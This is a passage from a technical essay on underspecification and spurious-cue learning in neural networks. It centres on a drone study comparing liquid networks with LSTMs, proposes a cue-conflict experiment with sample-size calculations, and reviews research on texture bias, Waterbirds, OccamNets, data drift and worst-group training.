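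To detect the problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of the same model that differed only in such details and gave them stress tests, which examine behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover. They found underspecification in every application they tried, including computer vision, medical imaging and language processing. Some copies behaved much better than others, whereas all should have got worse by the same amount if the training data had simply pushed every model towards the same wrong cue.

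*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) offers a way to measure this. Its method trains several models to perform similarly on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. The number of such models it can find indicates how far the task is from having a single solution. The paper concludes that when a task has more than one solution, more information about the task is needed. In the drone study, that information might be recordings of a pilot flying to a blue chair and past a red box.

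An architecture could help if it made the good solutions more likely, and D'Amour and colleagues found that favouring such solutions need not reduce performance on familiar data. But to show that liquid cells do this, researchers would have to compare many trained networks of each kind, because forty flights by one network still test only one example of its architecture.

Suppose half of all trained CfCs prefer the chair to a red box and half prefer the box, and the same is true of LSTMs. A researcher who trains one of each has a one-in-four chance of getting a CfC that prefers the chair and an LSTM that prefers the box. In forty flights each, the CfC might then approach the chair 36 times and the LSTM four times. This would clearly show that the two networks differ, even though both architectures are equally likely to produce either preference.

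The same problem affects comparisons of skill. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, include the variation between copies when they calculate the standard error of the difference between two models:

SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

SE_test is the error from using a limited number of tests, and each δ (delta) is the standard deviation across trained copies of one model. In simulations of medical imaging, a δ of one percentage point meant that two models had to differ by more than three points before anyone could confidently call one better.

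Trained drone networks can vary much more. In the test by Quach and colleagues with the target in a corner of the image, the standard deviation among five copies was 11.4 points for the CfC trained on irregular intervals and 8.7 for the LSTM. For the earlier lawn flights, SE_test is 9.0 points. If the networks in that study varied as much between copies, the full standard error would be

√(9.0² + 11.4² + 8.7²) = 16.9 points

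The CfC's 27.5-point lead on the lawn would then have a 95% interval from about −6 to 61, so it could be due to a lucky seed. Its 40-point lead on the patio would still be clear, with an interval from roughly 5 to 75. This calculation is only a rough guide, because its estimate of the spread comes from a different test, done in simulation with only five copies of each network.

One of the five CfCs trained on 3 images per second never succeeded in 100 corner tests, and neither did two of the five trained on 9 images per second. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a similar spread among reinforcement learning agents trained to reach assigned goals. Their success rates ranged from about 26% to 67% depending on the seed, even with the same environment, architecture and learning rule. This variation is in skill, not in which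 goal an agent pursues, so a test of goals has to measure both.

### A blue chair and a red box

The missing experiment is a cue-conflict test. Researchers would train many CfCs and many LSTMs on the same recordings, each from a different seed, then have each network choose between a red box and a blue chair of the same build as in training. A network that goes to the chair follows shape more than colour, and one that goes to the box follows colour more than shape. If the designers state beforehand that the intended goal is to fly to camping chairs, the blue chair is the right choice.

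The two kinds of network should be the same size. In the study by Quach and colleagues, each liquid core had about 12,300 parameters and the LSTM's core had 308,000. An LSTM with h cells, 128 inputs and four outputs has

4h(h + 129) + 4(h + 1)

parameters. With the 220 cells they used, that comes to 308,004. With 20 cells it is 12,004, close to the size of the liquid cores. A second group of larger LSTMs would be useful in case the small ones turn out to fly badly.

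The networks should also be equally skilled, which is easiest to achieve in the wood where the pilot flew. The CfC and the LSTM reached the chair about equally often there, and the familiar background would keep the effects of new objects separate from those of new scenery. If the researchers matched the networks for skill on the lawn instead, they might have to discard most of the LSTMs, and the remaining ones might be unusual. Once they knew what each network preferred in the wood, they could repeat the test on the lawn to see whether the preference was the same there.

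Each network would then make four kinds of flight:

1. To the red chair alone, to measure its skill at the trained task.
2. To the blue chair alone, to check that it can detect and approach the chair without the usual colour.
3. To the red box alone, to check that it can approach the box.
4. To the blue chair and the red box together, at the same distance and with the same apparent size, swapping sides between flights.

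On every flight, the researchers would record which object the drone approached, or that it approached neither.

The first stage of training in the drone study included flights to a storage box and a radio-controlled car, so a network might approach a red box because it had learned to fly to boxes. The researchers could avoid this problem by training only on the chair recordings that Chahine and colleagues published, or by replacing the box with a red object that looks unlike any of the first-stage targets.

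Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their maze agents in a similar way. They first checked that the agents were skilled in mazes where the intended goal and the wrong goal called for the same behaviour. In mazes that separated the goals, they gave a point for reaching the corner, which they had never rewarded in training, as well as for reaching the cheese. A low cheese score and a high corner score showed that an agent was still capable but pursuing something else. For the drones, the equivalent would be one score for approaching the chair and another for approaching the box.

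Testing one pair of objects would still leave other explanations open, since a network might choose the blue chair because it prefers large objects or thin metal legs. Brown and Young tested agents from each of more than 100 training procedures in over 250 unfamiliar environments, which shows much more about what an agent pursues. A drone study could at least also test the trained red chair against another red chair of the same apparent size, and a blue chair against a blue box.

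### How many networks the test would need

Suppose that 50% of trained LSTMs prefer the chair, as in the even split between shape and colour among the maze agents, and that 70% of trained CfCs do. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of networks needed of each kind is

n = [1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

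where p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.7 and p is their average, 0.6. The result is about 93 trained networks of each kind, or 186 in all.

More flights per network can't make up for having too few networks. They only show more clearly which object a particular network flies to more often, and a few flights are usually enough for that. If a network flies to one object 90% of the time, the majority of nine flights will correctly identify that object more than 99% of the time. Nine flights for each of 186 networks would give 1,674 choices between the chair and the box, plus the flights to single objects.

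A larger difference could be detected with far fewer networks. If 90% of CfCs and 50% of LSTMs preferred the chair, about 20 networks of each kind would be enough. An advantage large enough to be called "exclusive" should therefore show up in a fairly small experiment. Quach and colleagues trained five of each, which would usually be too few, because the result would be statistically significant only if at least four more CfCs than LSTMs preferred the chair, for example all five CfCs and one LSTM.

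Most of this testing could take place in simulation. Quach and colleagues have already built a photographic simulator that they can add new objects to, so adding a blue chair and a red box would be straightforward. The researchers could then fly a random sample of the networks on a real drone to check that those that chose the chair in simulation also choose it outdoors.

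## Whether the choice of architecture can reduce reliance on spurious cues

Suppose the experiment with the blue chair and the red box showed that CfCs choose the chair more often than LSTMs do. This would help a designer who wants a drone to find camping chairs, but hurt one who wants it to find anything in rescue-service red and happened to train it on a red chair. Both designers could have used the same recordings, so the training data doesn't identify which goal was intended.

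An architecture can favour one kind of cue over another, but it can't favour a cue because it is the intended one. How much this matters depends on how the intended and spurious cues differ.

### Position and identity

Sometimes a designer knows in advance that a class of cues is irrelevant, and can build a network that can't use those cues. Suppose a network looks at a strip of four cells and should output 1 if the strip contains a chair and 0 if it contains a bin. In training, the chair is always in cell 4 and the bin is always in cell 1. Each cell has two detectors, one for chairs and one for objects of any kind.

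Suppose the network has a separate weight for every detector in every cell, all starting at zero. The chair sets off both detectors in cell 4, so gradient descent raises those two weights to 0.5 each and leaves the others at zero. The training error is now zero, but the network has partly learned the rule "something is in cell 4". It outputs 0 for a chair in cell 1 and 0.5 for a bin in cell 4, although the chair should get the higher output.

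The network can instead add up each detector's responses over the four cells before it applies any weights. Many image classifiers do something similar, called pooling. The chair then gives a chair total of 1 and an object total of 1, while the bin gives 0 and 1. The only weights that fit both examples are 1 for the chair total and 0 for the object total. With these weights, the network is right about chairs and bins in every cell. The training data have not changed, but the network can no longer express the position rule.

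The designer still had to know that position was the wrong cue. If a drone's network pooled all its features this way, it could detect a chair but would lose the position information needed to choose which way to turn. Removing a network's memory involves a similar tradeoff, because it prevents the network from copying the last command but also discards any useful information from earlier inputs.

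### Colour and shape

The red chair's colour and shape are harder to separate because they appear in the same place at the same time. An architecture can do no more than make one of them easier to learn than the other. Suppose the vision head passes on the shape signal twice as strongly as the colour signal. By the formula from the two-cue example, k²/(1 + k²) with k = 2, shape then supplies 80% of the response and colour 20%, so a blue chair gets a response of 0.8 and a red box gets 0.2.

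The network's response to the right object is 0.8 for the designer who wants chairs and 0.2 for the designer who wants red things. If colour is the stronger signal, these values swap. They add up to 1 for every value of k, so changing k to help one designer hurts the other by the same amount.

In practice, the two intentions are probably not equally common. People mostly name solid objects by their shape, so an architecture that favoured shape might be right more often than not. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that no inductive bias is useful for every task, but that a preference for simple functions tends to work well on average.

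They also showed that a small architectural detail, the activation function, can change which cue a network learns. This function is the nonlinear curve that each unit applies to its input. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve the network's results on held-out data. For ordinary image classification, the search found curves very similar to those already in wide use. On data with shortcuts, different learned curves led networks to use different features of the image. But the outer loop needed held-out examples to learn which feature to favour, so the designer still had to specify the intended feature through the data.

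### Texture, shape and the training recipe

In the best-known cue-conflict test in image recognition, from 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks mostly classified the pictures by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture.

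Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the texture filled the whole picture, including the background, so it covered more area than the shape. It also carried colour and fragments of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed cues one at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories, rather than setting cues against each other. They used a smoothing filter to remove most of the texture, and destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy without texture. Without local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%.

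The same ResNet50 kept 62% without local shape after a modern training recipe, with longer training and more varied image distortions. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, kept 65%. The recipe therefore added 34 points with no change of architecture, and the newer design added only three more. Architecture did matter, though, since some other convolutional designs still depended heavily on local shape.

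Removing a cue tests something different from putting two cues in conflict. A network may perform well without texture when shape is available, but still rely on texture when the two disagree. The choice between a blue chair and a red box puts cues in conflict, so Burgert and colleagues' results cannot be used to predict how a drone would choose.

### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset allows a more direct comparison of architectures. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds that usually match the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst.

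In a vision transformer, every patch of an image can draw on every other patch. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, found that whether vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks depended on pretraining, the earlier training on a large general collection of images. After pretraining on 12.8 million images, their best transformer had a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% and their best convolutional network 80.5%. After pretraining on 1.3 million images, the same transformer design scored 44.6% and the same convolutional design 60.3%.

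They also pasted each bird onto both land and water and checked whether each network's answer changed. With the larger pretraining set, the transformer gave the same answer for 93.9% of the birds it had classified correctly, and the convolutional network for 92.9%. By that measure, the two were almost equally insensitive to the background.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers. A large, modern convolutional network with extensive pretraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%, practically the same as the best transformer's.

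Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, made a fairer comparison. They used eight networks of similar size, with 20 to 30 million parameters, all pretrained on the smaller collection. They searched for good settings for each in the same way and averaged the results over 16 seeds:

| Network | Family | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 34.4% |
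| BiT-S | Convolutional | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 47.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | Convolutional | 51.9% |
| Hiera-T | Transformer | 43.6% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 43.7% |
| DeiT3-S | Transformer | 51.5% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 52.1% |

All the figures are low partly because each network trained on only half the data, which leaves about 28 waterbirds on land. The best transformer and the best convolutional network are 0.2 points apart, while the convolutional networks differ from one another by up to 17.5 points. ViT-S and DeiT3-S, which have the same architecture but different pretraining recipes, are almost eight points apart. Some of ResNet50's deficit may also come from its recipe rather than its architecture.

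### Reliable cues and easy cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why networks use the background even when the bird is the more reliable guide. It distinguishes a cue's predictivity, how often it gives the right answer in training, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. A cue that covers many pixels, for example, is highly available.

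In one study, networks learned from artificial data with two cues. The core cue gave the right answer 90% of the time and the shortcut cue less often, but the shortcut was a stronger signal. Networks relied more on the shortcut when its signal was strong enough relative to the core cue's. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong, this bias grew with network depth. Linear networks showed relatively little of the bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

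The linear two-cue learner described earlier favoured the stronger cue, but its cues never disagreed in training. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the cues sometimes disagree, so a linear network has one best solution.

They also analysed a very wide network with one layer of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and block negative ones. Under several simplifying assumptions, the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 whenever

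a₁² · μ₁² > a₂² · μ₂²

Here a is a cue's availability, and μ is the distance of its average value from the dividing line between the two answers, in standard deviations. More reliable cues have a larger μ, which is 1.282 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.036 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network therefore favours the 85% cue over the 90% cue once it is more than 1.282/1.036, or about 1.24, times as available. A cue that is right only 60% of the time (μ = 0.253) would have to be about five times as available as the 90% cue. The inequality shows which cue the network favours, but not how strongly.

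Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the shortcut object was four times as large as the core object, a convolutional network used the shortcut rather than the core object, even when the shortcut was less reliable. With the bird photographs, accuracy on mismatched backgrounds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

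A camping chair ten metres away covers a small part of a drone's view, and grass and trees cover most of the rest. By this account, the background starts with a large advantage over the chair as a cue. The artificial flights in the drone study, which cropped the image ever closer to the chair, would have reduced that advantage for every architecture. That fits the finding that this extra data helped centre all the networks' saliency maps on the target.

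### Networks built to prefer simple rules

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *OccamNets*, tried to build resistance to spurious cues into the network itself. An OccamNet is a convolutional network with several exits, so it can answer after an early layer if the image is easy. A penalty in training discourages it from using more of the image than it needs.

The hardest OccamNet test used handwritten digits with six misleading cues, including the digit's size and colour, the background texture and stray letters. Each cue matched the digit in 95% of the training images. On test images without these correlations, a standard ResNet18 was right 36.8% of the time and the OccamNet version 65.0%. The OccamNet's accuracy dropped to 35.9% with only the final exit and to 48.2% without the penalty on image area. The full OccamNet's gain over the standard ResNet18 is the largest benefit from an architecture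 in any of these experiments, although the penalty changes the training objective as well as the design.

The improvement varied with the kind of cue. The table gives the difference in accuracy between digits that had their usual cue and digits that did not, so a smaller gap means less reliance on the cue:

| Misleading cue | Gap, ResNet18 | Gap, OccamNet |
|---|---|---|
| Stray letters | 11.0 points | −0.4 points |
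| Background texture | 43.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Digit colour | 46.4 points | 34.8 points |
| Digit size | 55.9 points | 32.9 points |

The OccamNet, which uses as little of the image as possible, completely ignored letters elsewhere in the picture. A gap of 34.8 points remained for the digit's colour, because the part of the image that contains the digit also contains its colour. A drone architecture with the same bias might ignore the trees, but it would have no obvious reason to use the chair's shape rather than its red colour.

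The benefit was also smaller on more natural images. On images of objects pasted onto misleading scenes, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 43.4%. On photographs of people's actions in typical settings, such as climbing on rock, it rose from 51.3% to 52.6%, which is less than the variation between training runs.

A preference for simple rules helps only if the intended rule is the simpler one. Shrestha and colleagues argue that recognising a digit by shape alone is simpler than recognising it by shape, colour and surroundings together. But "there is water in the picture" may well be simpler than any rule for recognising a waterbird. Teney and colleagues list shortcut learning among the cases where a preference for simplicity does harm.

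### A century of school portraits

In real use, misleading cues arise without anyone planting them. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared architectures on data that changed naturally over the years. One task was to predict the recorded sex of American high-school students from 37,921 yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Each network trained on all the portraits up to a given year and was then tested on later ones, which differed in hairstyles, clothes and photographic quality.

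A medium-sized convolutional network correctly classified 92.8% of portraits from the last period it had trained on, but its accuracy fell by 13.9 points on later ones. The accuracy of a small fully connected network, which has no built-in assumptions about images, fell by only 7.1 points, from 69.3%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that a strong inductive bias helps a network find the details that best separate the classes in one period, and that these details go out of date soonest.

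The small network's accuracy may have fallen less because the network had learned less to begin with. Guessing would score about 50%. The convolutional network's lead over guessing shrank from 42.8 points to 28.9, so it kept 68% of its lead, while the small network's lead shrank from 19.3 points to 12.2, so it kept 63%. The convolutional network was still about 17 points more accurate on later portraits.

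Results on text were similar. When predicting star ratings of product reviews, recurrent networks such as the LSTM started with the lowest error, but their error grew fastest. Averaged over all later periods, they still did about as well as a simple network that ignored word order. When sorting scientific papers by subject, all the architectures trained on the same pretrained text features, and all lost about three points. Holzinger and Colletti did not match network sizes, and none of the networks was liquid.

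### Pretrained features and the red ball

Some of the researchers behind the drone study later tried another way to make drones' skills transfer to new settings. In *Flex* (Chahine, Quach and colleagues, 2024), the drone uses a large vision network already trained to connect images with text. The researchers froze this network and trained only a small policy head, which turns the network's features into flight commands. The drone takes written instructions about where to go, such as "Fly to the blue ball."

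The researchers trained the drone on 300 simulated flights to plain red and blue balls. It then flew on a real campus lawn to targets such as a yellow star and a cardboard man in a wig, with no notable failures, although the researchers give no success rate for these flights. They credit the frozen features for this transfer, because the features are similar for a drawing of a watermelon and a photograph of one. The policy heads had no memory, so the system achieved this transfer without liquid cells or any other recurrent core.

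When all the training flights went to the red ball, however, the drones later flew to the red ball whatever the instruction. In simulated tests with a red and a blue ball, they succeeded about half the time. These drones flew capably to the wrong object, which is closer to goal misgeneralization than anything in the published liquid-network results. With no red ball in view, they followed the instruction, but not very well.

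Pretrained features did not stop the drones from learning to fly to the red ball regardless of the instruction, because that rule fitted every training flight. Adding training flights to a second ball prevented this, since only the instruction then showed which ball was the target. The drones then also followed instructions about objects they had never trained on.

Architecture still had some influence. Chahine and colleagues tried three kinds of policy head on the same features. The simplest, a fully connected network, could fly to the red and blue balls in a new scene but nearly always failed with other targets in that scene. The transformer head's success rate was at least ten percentage points higher than the convolutional head's, but the transformer also had about twice as many trainable parameters, which may have contributed.

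The frozen pretrained network has about 1.2 billion parameters and takes more than ten seconds to process an image on the drone's own computer, so the researchers ran it on a laptop over Wi-Fi. A liquid core with a small vision head needs far less computation.

Pretrained features can also introduce spurious cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) describes a network, pretrained on images and captions, that recognised a baby's dummy only 30.8% of the time when there was no baby in the picture. Its accuracy was 69.2 points higher when a baby was present.

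### Giving the exceptions more weight

Standard training minimises the average error, which can hide a serious failure on a few examples. If 99% of images have an error of 0.1 and the other 1% have an error of 3, the average is only 0.129. Worst-group training instead minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error. In this example that is the 1%, so improving on the other images doesn't lower the training loss.

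Retraining only the last layer takes less compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced this method, based on the idea that a network with standard training has already learned good features for both the bird and the background but gives them the wrong weights. Researchers freeze all the other layers and retrain the last one on a small set in which all the groups are equally common.

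Zhang and colleagues applied both methods to the same ResNet50, again with half the Waterbirds data. Their results and the pretraining results from Ghosal and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each change can do:

| Change | Worst-group accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to the best network of similar size | 34.4% to 52.1% | 17.6 points |
| Standard to worst-group training | 34.3% to 78.1% | 43.8 points |
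| Retraining only the last layer | 34.3% to 77.7% | 43.4 points |
| More pretraining images, transformer | 44.6% to 89.3% | 44.7 points |
| More pretraining images, convolutional network | 60.3% to 80.5% | 20.2 points |

The gains from pretraining may be slightly overstated, because the bird photographs in Waterbirds overlap with those in a standard pretraining dataset. The last-layer result is the most informative about architecture. Changing only the last layer more than doubled worst-group accuracy, so the original network evidently already contained the information it needed about the birds.

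These methods do not always work well. On the digits with six misleading cues, worst-group training reduced ResNet18's accuracy from 36.8% to 19.2%, while the OccamNet design raised it to 65.0%. Shrestha and colleagues had made a separate group for every combination of digit and cues, which must have left many groups tiny. On satellite images grouped by continent, Zhang and colleagues could not get worst-group training to help, and retraining the last layer added only 1.4 points. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that a network can remain susceptible to spurious cues even after its last layer is retrained.

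Changes to the architecture and the training method can also be combined. The best result on the digits, 69.6%, came from an OccamNet trained with a method that uses group labels.

### When nobody knows the spurious cue

Worst-group training needs group labels, and last-layer retraining needs a balanced dataset. Both methods normally require knowing what the spurious cue is. An architecture that resisted spurious cues would also protect against those nobody had thought of, which is one attraction of the claim that liquid networks do so.

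Researchers can find the exceptions without labels, however. For the photographs of actions, for example, Shrestha and colleagues briefly trained an ordinary network and picked out the images on which it did worst. Networks tend to learn the easy cue early, so these are often the images where it is misleading. The researchers note that groups found this way generally work less well than groups labelled by people.

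More recent methods have narrowed that gap. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) describes one that trains two networks without group labels. With a ResNet50 on the Waterbirds data, its worst-group accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 86.0% for worst-group training and 60.0% for standard training. However, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 89.6%.

Choosing an architecture still requires knowing which cues are spurious. OccamNets need no group labels in training, but for the two tests with large gains, the digits and the pasted objects, Shrestha and colleagues tuned them on validation images without the misleading patterns. In the four-cell example, pooling worked because the designer already knew that position did not matter.

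The objection is strongest where the training data contain no exceptions. Every camping chair in the drone recordings was red, so reweighting those flights could not teach a network to prefer the chair's shape to its colour. An architecture would still favour one cue, and it might happen to be the right one, but new flights, like those to the second ball in Flex, would show the network which cue to follow.
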